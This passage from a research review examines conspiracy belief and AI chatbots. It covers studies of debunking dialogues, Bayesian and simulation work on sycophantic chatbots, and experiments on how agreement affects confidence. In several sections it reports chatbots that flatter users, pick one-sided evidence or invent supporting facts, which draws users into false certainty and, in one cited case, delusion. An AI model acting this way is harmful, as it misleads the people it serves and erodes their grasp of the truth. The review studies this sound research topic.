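Supporters of a strict needs view could accept all this and still expect the old belief to return or another to replace it.

In the two months after a debunking dialogue, participants' average belief changed by 0.03 points (95% interval −2.2 to 2.3), so a rebound of more than a couple of points is unlikely. About a third of the participants had dropped out by then. They had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but they could have relapsed without the researchers knowing. Even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the average effect would have shrunk only from 17 points to 11.

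Two months may be too short to catch a relapse that depends on events, such as another closure in the next county. But a need that steadily sustains a belief should have had some effect in that time.

To look for replacement beliefs, the researchers checked the 15 theories that participants had rated at the start, excluding any that matched the participant's own. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points after a debunking dialogue and rose by 1.6 points after a control conversation. Two months later, average belief in the debunking group was still 2.5 points below its starting level. The effect was larger for theories that a participant had initially believed, with belief falling by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. Some fall is likely in both groups, because people who give a high rating once often give a slightly lower one the next time. After two months, a gap of 5.3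 points between the groups remained.

Substitution would produce the opposite result. The test is imperfect, though, because the list contained famous theories, such as those about Princess Diana's death and the recipe for Coca-Cola. If the resident took up a new theory that the county was poisoning the wells, the list would not have included it. It also would not have included a replacement that wasn't a conspiracy theory, such as a new political cause.

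Most participants also had little to replace, because they had not given up their theory. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had a debunking dialogue ended below 50 on the scale, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. A person who goes from 84 to 66 is less sure but can presumably still get from the theory whatever they got before. A better test of substitution would look only at the people who ended below 50.

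### What the results mean for psychological needs

The results are strong evidence against the strict version of the needs view, which implies that facts should barely change believers' minds, but much weaker evidence against the broader claim that needs help to produce conspiracy beliefs. The experiments varied what people read about their theory and did not vary their needs. Evidence might remove a belief whatever first made it attractive, just as someone who buys a lottery ticket because they are desperate for money can still throw it away when they see the winning numbers.

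*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) says its results call into question theories that treat needs as the primary drivers of conspiracy belief, but do not rule out some role for needs. Daniel Toribio-Florez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, thinks that even calling those theories into question goes too far. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024), he points out that the needs models predict that meeting people's needs can prevent or reduce conspiracy beliefs. An experiment that reduces belief by another route does not contradict that prediction. He seems to be right about the logic, but the results remove one of the main reasons for thinking that needs must be involved, which was that believers appeared to be immune to facts.

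The dialogues may also have met some needs. Someone who wants a firm answer about the hospital could get one from a clear account of its finances. The model's replies were often kind, too. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read the published transcripts and found that the model frequently used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflective listening. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, tried a public version of the system and received replies that opened with appreciation for the user's "candor and critical view". Because the model praised the person while contradicting the claim, the experiments did not cleanly compare evidence with validation.

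"Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" offers some evidence that counterevidence, rather than friendly attention, reduced belief. GPT-4 Turbo classified the tactics in each conversation and found extensive use of evidence-based alternative explanations in 83% of them. Efforts to build rapport were mostly moderate, and attempts to address psychological needs were rarer still, but nobody had checked these classifications against human judgments. The control conversations are more informative, because they also gave participants several minutes of friendly attention from the same model, and belief barely moved. However, a chat about firefighters does not show believers that somebody takes their suspicions seriously, so the control conversations cannot rule out that this contributed to the effect.

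In the election experiment, the dialogues reduced belief more than simply telling participants that their claim was incorrect. Dialogues tailored to participants' information and dialogues tailored to their values did not differ significantly in their effect. This suggests that telling people they are wrong is not enough and that appealing to their values adds little, though shared values are not the same as a need for control or a need to feel special. To find out which parts of a conversation reduce belief, researchers have to vary them separately, as *Just the facts* did with eight versions of the dialogue.

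### Paid volunteers, self-reports and the people who still believe

Participants in the 2024 study were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money, and the authors acknowledge that committed activists might respond differently. Some participants may never have been very attached to their theory. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, John Kerr, a public health researcher at the University of Otago, mentions a study that tracked Australians and New Zealanders for seven months and found that some moved in and out of conspiracy beliefs. This can't explain the result, because it would have affected the control group equally, but it could mean that the sample included many people who were easy to persuade.

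A repeat of the procedure used 101 people from a survey company whose respondents are less practiced at academic studies, and their belief fell by 11 points. But that test had no control group, and only 211 of the 901 people who entered the survey passed the attention checks. Later experiments have extended the method to antisemitic theories and, in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, to theories about an assassination attempt that had happened a few days earlier.

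Dollman found that 61% of visitors to the project's public website became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. These visitors came without being paid, but they were far from representative of believers. More of them had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma, 68% leaned Democratic, and some said at the start that they were completely certain their theory was false. About a third of visitors chose not to share their data, and they may well have been the most suspicious. Without a control group, we also can't tell whether the conversation made the 17% more certain or they would have given a higher rating the second time anyway.

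Another objection is that participants may have reported lower belief because they could see what the researchers wanted. The two-month follow-up makes this less likely, since people would have had to remember to keep up the pretense. A change in behavior would be more convincing, but the second experiment measured intentions by self-report. After the debunking dialogues, participants said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it, though few had wanted to in the first place.

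The researchers did try to measure an action by having GPT-4 Turbo write petitions against each participant's theory and asking whether the participant would sign. But many of the petitions did not clearly oppose the theory. For someone who thought that the government was hiding aliens, for example, the model wrote a petition demanding more openness about aliens. Raters read 404 of the petitions, and a majority agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 49% of cases, so the researchers dropped the measure. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues later came closer to measuring behavior by asking participants to write mock social media posts. Debunking made the posts considerably more accurate, while bunking had little effect on them.

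Toribio-Florez also objects that belief fell by 20% on average but by much less among the people who worry us most. He puts the effect at no more than 10% for people with strong conspiracy beliefs, for those whose theory is central to their worldview and for those with little trust in AI or institutions. A person whose belief falls from 95 to 85 still believes the theory. This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to reach a radicalized group, and Costello himself calls the dialogue "not a miracle cure" in Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

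A smaller fall does not necessarily mean that strong believers resist evidence more, however. Suppose that we read the ratings as probabilities and convert them to odds:

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\text{rating}}{100 - \text{rating}}.$$

The average participant in the first experiment went from 84 to 66, which cuts the odds from about 5.3 to 1.9, a factor of 2.7. If equally persuasive evidence cut a stronger believer's odds by the same factor, that person would go from 95 to only about 88, moving 7 points instead of 18 despite taking the evidence just as seriously. This can't be the whole explanation, because the importance of a theory reduced the effect even after the researchers accounted for initial belief. People also don't use the scale quite like a probability. Among Dollman's visitors, the most common pair of ratings was 100 before and 100 after, and no evidence could move a person who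 really assigned a probability of 100%.

Wardle and colleagues focus on participants who resisted. Some thought the model was naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". Others objected to its sources, including a participant who was reluctant to accept official government statements as proof of openness. Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, and that before-and-after ratings can't show how anyone reached their conclusion. The transcripts don't establish how often beliefs grew stronger, but they point to a gap in the view that believers lack good counterevidence. The resident could read an excellent explanation of the hospital's finances and reject it because it comes from the state auditor. He would then have met the counterevidence but seen no reason to believe it. The larger effects among people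 who trust institutions fit this explanation.

They also raise the possibility that people deferred to the machine as an authority. A later experiment makes that less likely. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, the dialogues worked whether or not participants perceived their partner as AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* describes another study in which people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the model's rational, evidence-focused approach. People don't always know what changed their minds, but we would expect both findings if the arguments mattered most.

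### What this view predicts for validating assistants

If believers mainly lack good counterevidence, a validating assistant does harm through the information it provides and leaves out. The one-sided list of other towns should make the resident more confident. A compliment on his insight should do little, unless he takes it to mean that the assistant has checked the theory and found it sound. If the needs view is right, however, praise should matter in itself.

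This view needs qualifying, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that models arguing against a conspiracy theory were not consistently more persuasive than models arguing for it, although debunking produced more of the large changes in belief. People responded to what looked like good evidence, and false or selective evidence can look good to someone who can't check it. The resident's concern for the truth would then give him limited protection. If he asks an assistant for the facts and it supplies only those that support his theory, his willingness to learn from evidence may make him surer of it.

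## The view that agreement misleads even a rational user

Suppose that the hospital resident has no particular wish for the plot to be real. He thinks it 50% likely and asks an assistant about it. The assistant gives him five supporting items, such as a land purchase near another closed hospital, and he judges each item twice as likely to turn up if the theory is true as if it is false. If the items are independent, Bayes' rule tells him to double his odds for each one:

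$$\frac{1}{1} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{1}$$

Odds of 32 to 1 equal a probability of about 97%. His arithmetic is right, and he has not let his hopes or fears influence it.

His mistake is about the assistant. Doubling the odds makes sense for an item that he came across by chance or that an impartial researcher picked out. But the assistant chose to show him these items, so the ratio he needs is

$$\frac{P(\text{assistant shows this item} \mid \text{theory true})}{P(\text{assistant shows this item} \mid \text{theory false})}.$$

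If the assistant would have found five supporting items for any theory, this ratio is 1 and he should stay at 50%.

Even a mild suspicion of the assistant should limit how much its support persuades him. Suppose he thinks there is a one in ten chance that it supports whatever it hears, and that otherwise it picks items impartially, so that an item supports the theory two times in three if the theory is true and one time in three if it is false. Five supporting items in a row should then raise his confidence in the theory only to 68%. If he starts out thinking there is a one in two chance that the assistant supports everything, the same five items should raise his confidence in the theory only to 53% and leave him about 94% sure that the assistant supports everything.

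On this view, a person who has no frustrated need and reasons well can still become badly overconfident, just by making a wrong assumption about where the evidence came from. This is an easy mistake to make. Batista and Griffiths cite research on search engines in which people searched for, say, the health risks of caffeine, got matching results, and didn't correct for the slant of their query. Unlike a search engine, which can only return pages that exist, a chatbot can write new support on request.

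### Evidence drawn from a person's own guess

Batista and Griffiths turn this into a general argument by comparing two assistants. An impartial one draws its items from the world as it is. If there was no plot, about one item in three will still support the theory, so in a run of fifteen, about five should support it and ten should count against it. That moves the resident from even odds to odds of 1 to 32, or about 3%, and further items will tend to bring him closer to the truth.

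The agreeing assistant receives the resident's guess and then draws items as if the guess were right. These items tend to favor the guess whether or not it is true. If he keeps treating them as independent evidence, he becomes more and more certain of a guess he made on very little information.

Across many users, though, average belief goes nowhere. Imagine 100 residents who all think the plot 50% likely, half of whom happen to say that it was real and half that it wasn't. The assistant gives each of them five items on their own side. Fifty people end at 97% and fifty at 3%, so the average is still 50%, but everyone now feels sure. The general result is

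$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,\right] = p(h \mid d_0),$$

where h is any hypothesis, d₀ is what people knew beforehand and d₁ is the assistant's item. The average runs over the guesses that people might voice and the items that they might get in return.

The proof assumes that people voice each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it, so someone who is 60% confident there is a plot says "plot" 60% of the time. Many people probably just say what they think is most likely. If everyone in the town started at 60% and said "plot", the assistant would push them all the same way, and the average would move towards what the town already suspected, whether or not it was true.

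### The number puzzle

The experiment with the numbers 2, 4, 6 tested this argument on 557 people. Each talked to GPT-5.1 for three rounds. In every round they saw three numbers, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The researchers varied how the assistant chose its examples. In the groups where the researchers controlled the choice, every example had to fit the real rule, which was three even numbers.

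| How the assistant behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Took examples from a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose examples that broke the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person, with no instruction about examples | 11.8% | shown only in a graph |
| Chose examples that fitted the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

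People who talked to the unmodified assistant were about a fifth as likely to find the rule as people who got random examples, and they ended up more confident than they began. Confidence fell sharply in the random group, which was mostly appropriate, since someone who guessed "increases by 2" and then saw numbers in no particular order had learned that the guess was wrong, even if they couldn't think of a better one. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the examples fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 when the examples contradicted it.

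The discovery rate was 8.4% with examples that fitted the guess and 14.1% with examples that contradicted it, a difference that could be due to chance. Random examples may have worked better than deliberately contrary ones because they ruled out more guesses at once. If the guess was "increases by 2", for instance, the contrary assistant might offer 2, 8, 14, which doesn't rule out "even numbers in rising order". The scoring was also strict, and counted "even numbers increasing by 2" as a failure.

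More people also dropped out of the random group, where about 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. This can't explain much of the difference, because even if everyone who left the random group had kept their original confidence, that group's average would still have fallen by about 48 points.

Batista and Griffiths say that the unmodified assistant behaved indistinguishably from one told to confirm people's guesses. Their test counted two groups' discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is a wide margin when one of the rates is 5.9%. Still, the unmodified assistant's users became more confident even though nobody had told it to agree. Training on human ratings could explain this, or the model may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of it.

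The dullness of the task helps narrow down which needs could be involved. Nobody's safety or standing depends on whether three numbers must go up by two, so the wish for control or for pride in one's group can hardly explain the rise in confidence. The wish for a firm answer might explain it, since people can want closure even on a puzzle, but the experiment didn't measure that wish.

The puzzle's dullness also limits what we can learn from it about the resident. He may have thought about the hospital for months, which could make him harder to persuade in either direction. He can also look things up elsewhere, while the participants saw only the examples the assistant gave them. And it is harder to settle whether a land purchase is suspicious than whether a set of numbers fits a rule.

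### A simulated conversation of a hundred rounds

The puzzle lasted three rounds. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated much longer conversations, in which each reply could affect what the user said next. The simulated user wants to know which of two answers is true, for example whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

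1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each answer as often as they currently believe it.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. With a fixed probability, which the researchers call the sycophancy rate, the chatbot gives the reply that best supports the user's opinion, and invents it if neither fact will do. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
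4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false answer by 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure of that answer after receiving twelve more replies for it than against it. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate and counted how many users ever reached 99%.

With an impartial chatbot, almost no users spiraled towards the false answer. The share was significantly higher even at a sycophancy rate of 10%, and it reached half at 100%. At that rate, the facts play no part. The chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, with no aim of persuading them of anything. The user's first opinion is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the chatbot's support makes the user more likely to voice it again. Some users therefore spiral towards the false answer and others towards the true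 one, for equally bad reasons.

To check that the feedback mattered, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one did at every rate. So in the simulation, agreement added to the harm done by false claims.

### Truthful replies and warned users

Two remedies seem obvious: make chatbots stick to the truth, and tell people that chatbots flatter. Chandra and colleagues tried both.

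The truthful chatbot could report only real facts, but it chose whichever one suited the user better. It misled fewer people than the chatbot that could invent facts, but false certainty still became more common as the sycophancy rate rose, and the increase was detectable even at 10%. The chatbot had two facts to choose from in each round, and often at least one supported the wrong conclusion. Similarly, if the resident's assistant mentions only the towns where developers bought land after a hospital closed, the list can mislead the resident even if every town on it is real.

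The warned user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often, and has to work out both the answer and the sycophancy rate from the replies. The warning helped a great deal, keeping the share of users who became 99% sure of the false answer below 2% in every condition. At sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, that share was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the risk fell, because users can tell that a chatbot is sycophantic when it nearly always agrees. Warned users were more vulnerable to the chatbot that reported only true facts than to the one that could invent them, perhaps because selection is harder to notice when every fact is real.

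Someone who knows the chatbot's strategy can still fall for it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a problem in economics. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and that a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further evidence, the judge would convict nobody. A prosecutor picks a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Half of the people it flags are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, despite knowing how the test works. Similarly, support from a chatbot that is only sometimes sycophantic is still some evidence, and a careful user who gives it the proper weight will occasionally be misled.

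But this happens only occasionally. To go from 50% to 99% in favor of a false answer, a user must see replies that are 99 times as likely under the false answer as under the true one. If the user's assumptions about the chatbot are right on average, that can happen in at most one conversation in 99. So although the paper's title mentions ideal Bayesians, the dramatic results come from users who reason perfectly from a false assumption. In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) reran the model with 50-round conversations and found the same contrast. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, 44.5% of unwarned users became sure of the false answer, compared with fewer than 0.2% of warned users.

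Konigsberg also had each user talk to a friend afterwards, and argues that warned users protect themselves but still pass on a hidden bias. On average, the friends of warned users did end up almost as far from the truth as the friends of unwarned users. A less alarming explanation is that warned users, having learned to distrust the chatbot, stay near 50% and have little to tell their friends, while some unwarned users are right and others wrong, which averages out to much the same error. In both cases the friend learns less than they could have, but unwarned users spread most of the confident errors.

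If real people reasoned like the simulated user, a warning should work very well. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their conduct as justified. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and thought it less objective, but they were not significantly less convinced that they had been in the right.

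The researchers suggest that agreement may work partly by making people feel understood and cared for, which the banner did not change. If so, the Bayesian account leaves out something important that sounds rather like a need. Other possible explanations are that people can't tell from a general warning whether the chatbot is flattering them at that moment, and that they may assume only others are gullible. The results are also compatible with the banner having a small benefit. And a quarrel with a friend involves a person's view of themselves more directly than most conspiracy theories do, so warnings might help the hospital resident more. But according to Chandra and colleagues, Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy and still kept spiraling.

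### How far real users resemble simulated ones

The simulated user faces a question with two possible answers, knows exactly how strongly each fact supports either answer, and learns about the subject only from the chatbot. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* also argues that the model shows a plausible mechanism but not how often it operates. Chandra and colleagues reply that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when people are. That is a fair point, but people may also have defenses that the simulated user lacks, such as asking a neighbor, losing interest, or distrusting a source that never disagrees with them.

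There is evidence that ordinary chatbots often do people more good than this view suggests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 Americans decisions of 30 kinds, such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, in some of the tasks, discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the person's leaning. Yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the reverse.

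This is probably because the other 38% contained things people hadn't thought of. In tasks with a correct answer, the chat reduced people's errors. When the researchers told the chatbot to make people feel confident in their leaning, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the two sides no longer moved closer together, though they didn't move further apart either. This version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and reduced their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. The share of supporting considerations also predicted the effect on people's choices better than flattery did, as we would expect if selected evidence is what misleads them.

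These figures suggest that the simulations may exaggerate the problem. Chandra and colleagues take 50% to 70% as a rough sycophancy rate for current chatbots. Assuming an even-handed chatbot splits its considerations equally, one that takes the user's side about a quarter of the time and is otherwise even-handed would produce the 62% that Conlon and Schwardmann observed. But their participants had only a mild leaning on an unfamiliar task. The resident arrives with a theory and may ask for support outright, so he could get a much more one-sided answer.

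There are signs of the feedback loop in real conversations, not only in simulations. Mehta, Moore and Anthis (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analyzed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person mainly drives the delusion. People had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, and the chatbot's influence on them lasted longer. But the study covered only people with delusions, and we can't tell from the logs whether they were weighing the replies as evidence or responding to something else, such as being believed.

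### Certainty without a need

On the Bayesian account, the resident would become surer of his theory after an evening with an assistant even if he had no special wish for certainty and had merely mistaken selected evidence for a fair sample. His increased confidence therefore doesn't show that he wanted certainty and the assistant supplied it. Becoming surer is also not always a mistake. In the tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested made people both more certain and more accurate.

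Researchers could separate the explanations by telling people afterwards that the assistant had chosen its items to fit their guess. Someone who had treated the items as evidence should then mostly return to their original belief, while someone who wanted the conclusion has a motive to keep it. The test is imperfect, since people sometimes keep a belief out of habit after learning that the evidence for it was worthless.

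Researchers could also measure people's need for closure beforehand. On the Bayesian account, two people who start with the same belief and the same assumptions about the assistant should change their belief by the same amount, even if one has a stronger need for closure. If that person's belief changed more, the need would be part of the cause. It might work by affecting their assumptions about the assistant, since a person who badly wants an answer may be slower to ask how the assistant came up with it.

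## Does agreement satisfy the wish for certainty?

Agreement from an assistant will probably make the hospital resident more certain that there was a plot, but it may not ease any discomfort he felt at not knowing. Psychologists have studied people who can't stand open questions and how agreeing chatbots affect people's confidence, but hardly anyone has connected the two.

### The need for closure

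People with a strong need for closure want order and predictability, and dislike ambiguity. Questionnaires ask them, for instance, whether they feel uncomfortable when they don't know why something happened in their lives. In *Addicted to answers*, Marchlewska, Cichocka and Kossowska (2017) write that such people "seize" on the first information that promises an answer, then "freeze" on it and resist anything that would reopen the question. In an earlier experiment they cite, people with a strong need for closure reported distress when they couldn't reach an answer, and their skin showed electrical signs of arousal. Marchlewska says in Science in Poland's *Spreading conspiracy theories builds inter-group hatred* that some people "even prefer a false explanation to no answer".

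On this account, conspiracy theories have no special appeal, and a person who badly wants an answer would take whichever one is at hand. The need for closure should therefore increase conspiracy belief only when somebody has just offered a conspiracy theory and no firmer explanation competes with it. That might be why earlier surveys, which offered people no theory about a particular event, found only weak and non-significant correlations between the need for closure and conspiracy belief.

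Marchlewska and colleagues tested this with 245 Polish internet users, who filled in a need-for-closure questionnaire and read an article about the European Union paying for refugees to stay in Poland. Under the article, some participants saw reader comments alleging that the EU was using the refugees to cause chaos and gain power over Poland, while others saw comments approving of the EU's plan. The conspiratorial comments did not significantly raise average belief in such a plot. But among the people who saw them, each extra point of need for closure went with 0.97 more points of conspiracy belief (both on scales from 1 to 6). Among those who saw the approving comments, the figure was 0.29, which could be due to chance. Most people's need for closure was within about half a point of the average, which corresponds to a difference of roughly half a point in belief among those who saw the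 conspiratorial comments.

Their second experiment, with 455 people, varied whether the event had a known explanation. Half the participants read about the Malaysia Airlines plane that disappeared in 2014 and were reminded that nobody knew why. The other half read about the Germanwings crash of 2015, which investigators had traced to a pilot who deliberately flew into a mountain. Some in each half then saw comments blaming Russia. Among those who saw these comments, people with more need for closure tended to believe more in a plot behind the unexplained disappearance (0.39 points per point of need) and believed less in a plot behind the explained crash (−0.44). When the comments didn't mention Russia, need for closure made no clear difference to belief in a plot behind either event.

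The reversal is the most interesting result because it suggests that the same wish can protect people from a conspiracy theory if a firm explanation reaches them first. But the evidence is thin. The 0.39 was not quite significant, and the overall pattern in the second experiment was no longer significant once the researchers put back two people with unusual answers. The researchers call the effects small. They also point out that they measured people's need for closure without changing it, so prejudice against outsiders or a preference for strong authority might explain part of the result.

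These experiments also differ from the resident's situation. The participants met a ready-made theory about an event they had probably not brooded over, so the experiments tested seizing. The resident already has his theory when he opens the assistant, so what matters is whether an agreeing reply helps him freeze on it.

*The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* (Staszak, Maciejowska and colleagues, 2022) offers tentative evidence that conspiracy belief brings relief. Its survey of 380 Polish adults in autumn 2020 produced results consistent with conspiracy beliefs lowering fear of the virus in people who avoid ambiguity or are closed-minded. But the survey took all its measurements at once, so it cannot establish that the beliefs lowered fear. Theories that play down the disease could also reduce fear without satisfying a wish for an answer, and fear of a virus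 is different from discomfort at an unanswered question. The two-week German study by Liekefett and colleagues linked conspiracy belief to more distress at uncertainty itself.

### Seeing patterns in chance events

The wish to understand may also show up as a readiness to see patterns that aren't there, which psychologists call illusory pattern perception. Gligorić and colleagues measured it by showing people five chaotic modern paintings and asking how much of a pattern they saw in each. They took the paintings from Jan-Willem van Prooijen and others, whose work they cite as evidence that the tendency drives conspiracy beliefs. But pattern perception, like need for closure, was not among the three measures that held up in the Gligorić team's combined model.

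Seeing patterns is a habit of perception more than a desire, and someone could have the habit without minding open questions at all. It belongs in this discussion because patterns are raw material for answers, and because chance produces so many of them. Suppose that the resident remembers 20 things that happened around the hospital in its last year. They form

$$\frac{20 \times 19}{2} = 190$$

pairs. If only 2% of unrelated pairs look suspicious together, he can still expect to find about four suspicious pairs. On his own he might notice one of them. An assistant that has been told about all 20 events can go through every pair in seconds and write a plausible sentence about each of the four.

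### A reply without loose ends

Suppose the resident mentions three things that have been bothering him, and the assistant replies: "Once you ask who gains, the closure makes sense. The owners stopped hiring nurses in March so that the wards would look empty. A developer bought the land next door in June because the owners had told him what was coming. When the state signed off on the closure in August, it was keeping its side of the deal."

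This reply offers certainty in three ways. It gives one complete explanation. It uses "so that" and "because" to connect facts that the resident had only listed, though nobody has checked those connections. It also expresses no doubt. A reply could do one of these without the others, for example by listing possible connections and calling them all guesses.

A firm, accurate account of the hospital's finances could have the same three features. If Marchlewska and colleagues are right about the need for closure, people with a strong need for it should find both replies attractive, particularly the one they read first. So the wish for certainty doesn't by itself favor agreement. Agreement appeals more to the resident mainly because he has already chosen his answer, and a reply that confirms it spares him from reopening the question.

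### What agreement did to political opinions

The largest relevant experiments are in Rathje, Ye and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). The three experiments had 3,285 participants in total and focused on short conversations about politics. The researchers measured how extreme participants' opinions were, how certain they felt about them, how much they enjoyed the conversation, and how biased they thought the chatbot was.

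Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes how the experiments were designed. In the first, 1,083 Americans stated their view of gun control and then talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was told to validate and affirm the person's view, and the disagreeable version was told to question it and open the person up to other perspectives. A third version had no special instructions, and a control version chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

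*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot, which had been instructed to agree, made people's opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and increased their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but each came from a single brief conversation about a subject on which many Americans made up their minds long ago. Ordinary GPT-4o, given no special instructions, did not significantly increase extremity on this topic, although the researchers had expected it to.

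The third experiment comes closest to separating certainty from the pleasure of being agreed with. The researchers made two versions of both the sycophantic and the disagreeable chatbot, one that supplied facts and one that only affirmed or disagreed, and tested them on 1,183 people using GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. When both chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the sycophantic one ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when neither supplied facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove enjoyment.

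This result is some evidence against the idea that agreement satisfies a wish for certainty. Telling people they are right, with nothing added, is close to pure reassurance, yet it made them happier without making their views more extreme. The finding fits better with the Bayesian account, in which people mistake selected facts for a fair sample. The need for closure could still play a role, because someone who wants to settle a question might need information to settle it with. Finding no difference between two groups is also weak evidence that there is no effect, since a small one could have gone undetected.

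The participants also tended to think the sycophantic chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased. This mistake is what makes selected facts dangerous, and it could help someone freeze on an answer. If the resident hears agreement as neutral and correction as slanted, he has an excuse to discount the only replies that could change his mind. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, participants also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

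People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and chose them over the disagreeable ones. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants did not prefer a more sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one, and did not turn to AI more in the tasks where its advice was more polarizing. The two results are compatible if people mostly dislike being challenged rather than seek out agreement. An ordinary assistant already agrees a good deal, so more agreement may add little.

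These experiments concerned political opinions, not conspiracy theories. Whether the government should restrict guns is largely a question about values and policy, and a person can become surer of their view without learning that anything happened. The resident wants to know whether particular people struck a particular deal. That kind of mystery probably engages the need for closure more than a familiar political argument does, so agreement might affect him more. But political opinions are also part of people's identities, and agreement about those may be unusually pleasant. We can't tell from the experiments whether agreement would affect him more or less than it affected the participants.

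Agreement has made people more confident in at least one other setting, far from politics. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that people who consulted agreeable chatbots about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right, and less empathetic. Iyer describes experiments by Myra Cheng and others on such conflicts, with 1,604 participants. The researchers attribute the effect partly to the agreeable replies being less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A chatbot discussing a quarrel has few outside facts to select from, but it can still make the user's account tidier by leaving out the other person.

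### Debunking before the facts were in

If people hold on to conspiracy theories because they want an answer, it should be hard to persuade them to give up a theory without offering another explanation. Two experiments in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested debunking when there was often little to offer instead. The first ran 3 to 11 days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024. Almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives, and he had left no manifesto. The second ran 6 to 8 days after a gunman killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. By then the public knew somewhat more, including messages the suspect had sent to his partner and engraved on bullets.

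As in the 2024 debunking experiments, participants rated a model's summary of their own view. The researchers analyzed the people whose answers suggested a conspiracy theory, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment. Half the participants had a debunking dialogue with a version of Google's Gemini. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, with citations to news organizations. The remaining quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

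The table shows how much more the debunking dialogue changed people's answers than each alternative did, in points on a 100-point scale. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| What people rated | Trump, compared with unrelated chat | Trump, compared with fact list | Kirk, compared with unrelated chat | Kirk, compared with fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
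| "There is a cover-up or conspiracy" | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Hidden factors behind the event | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

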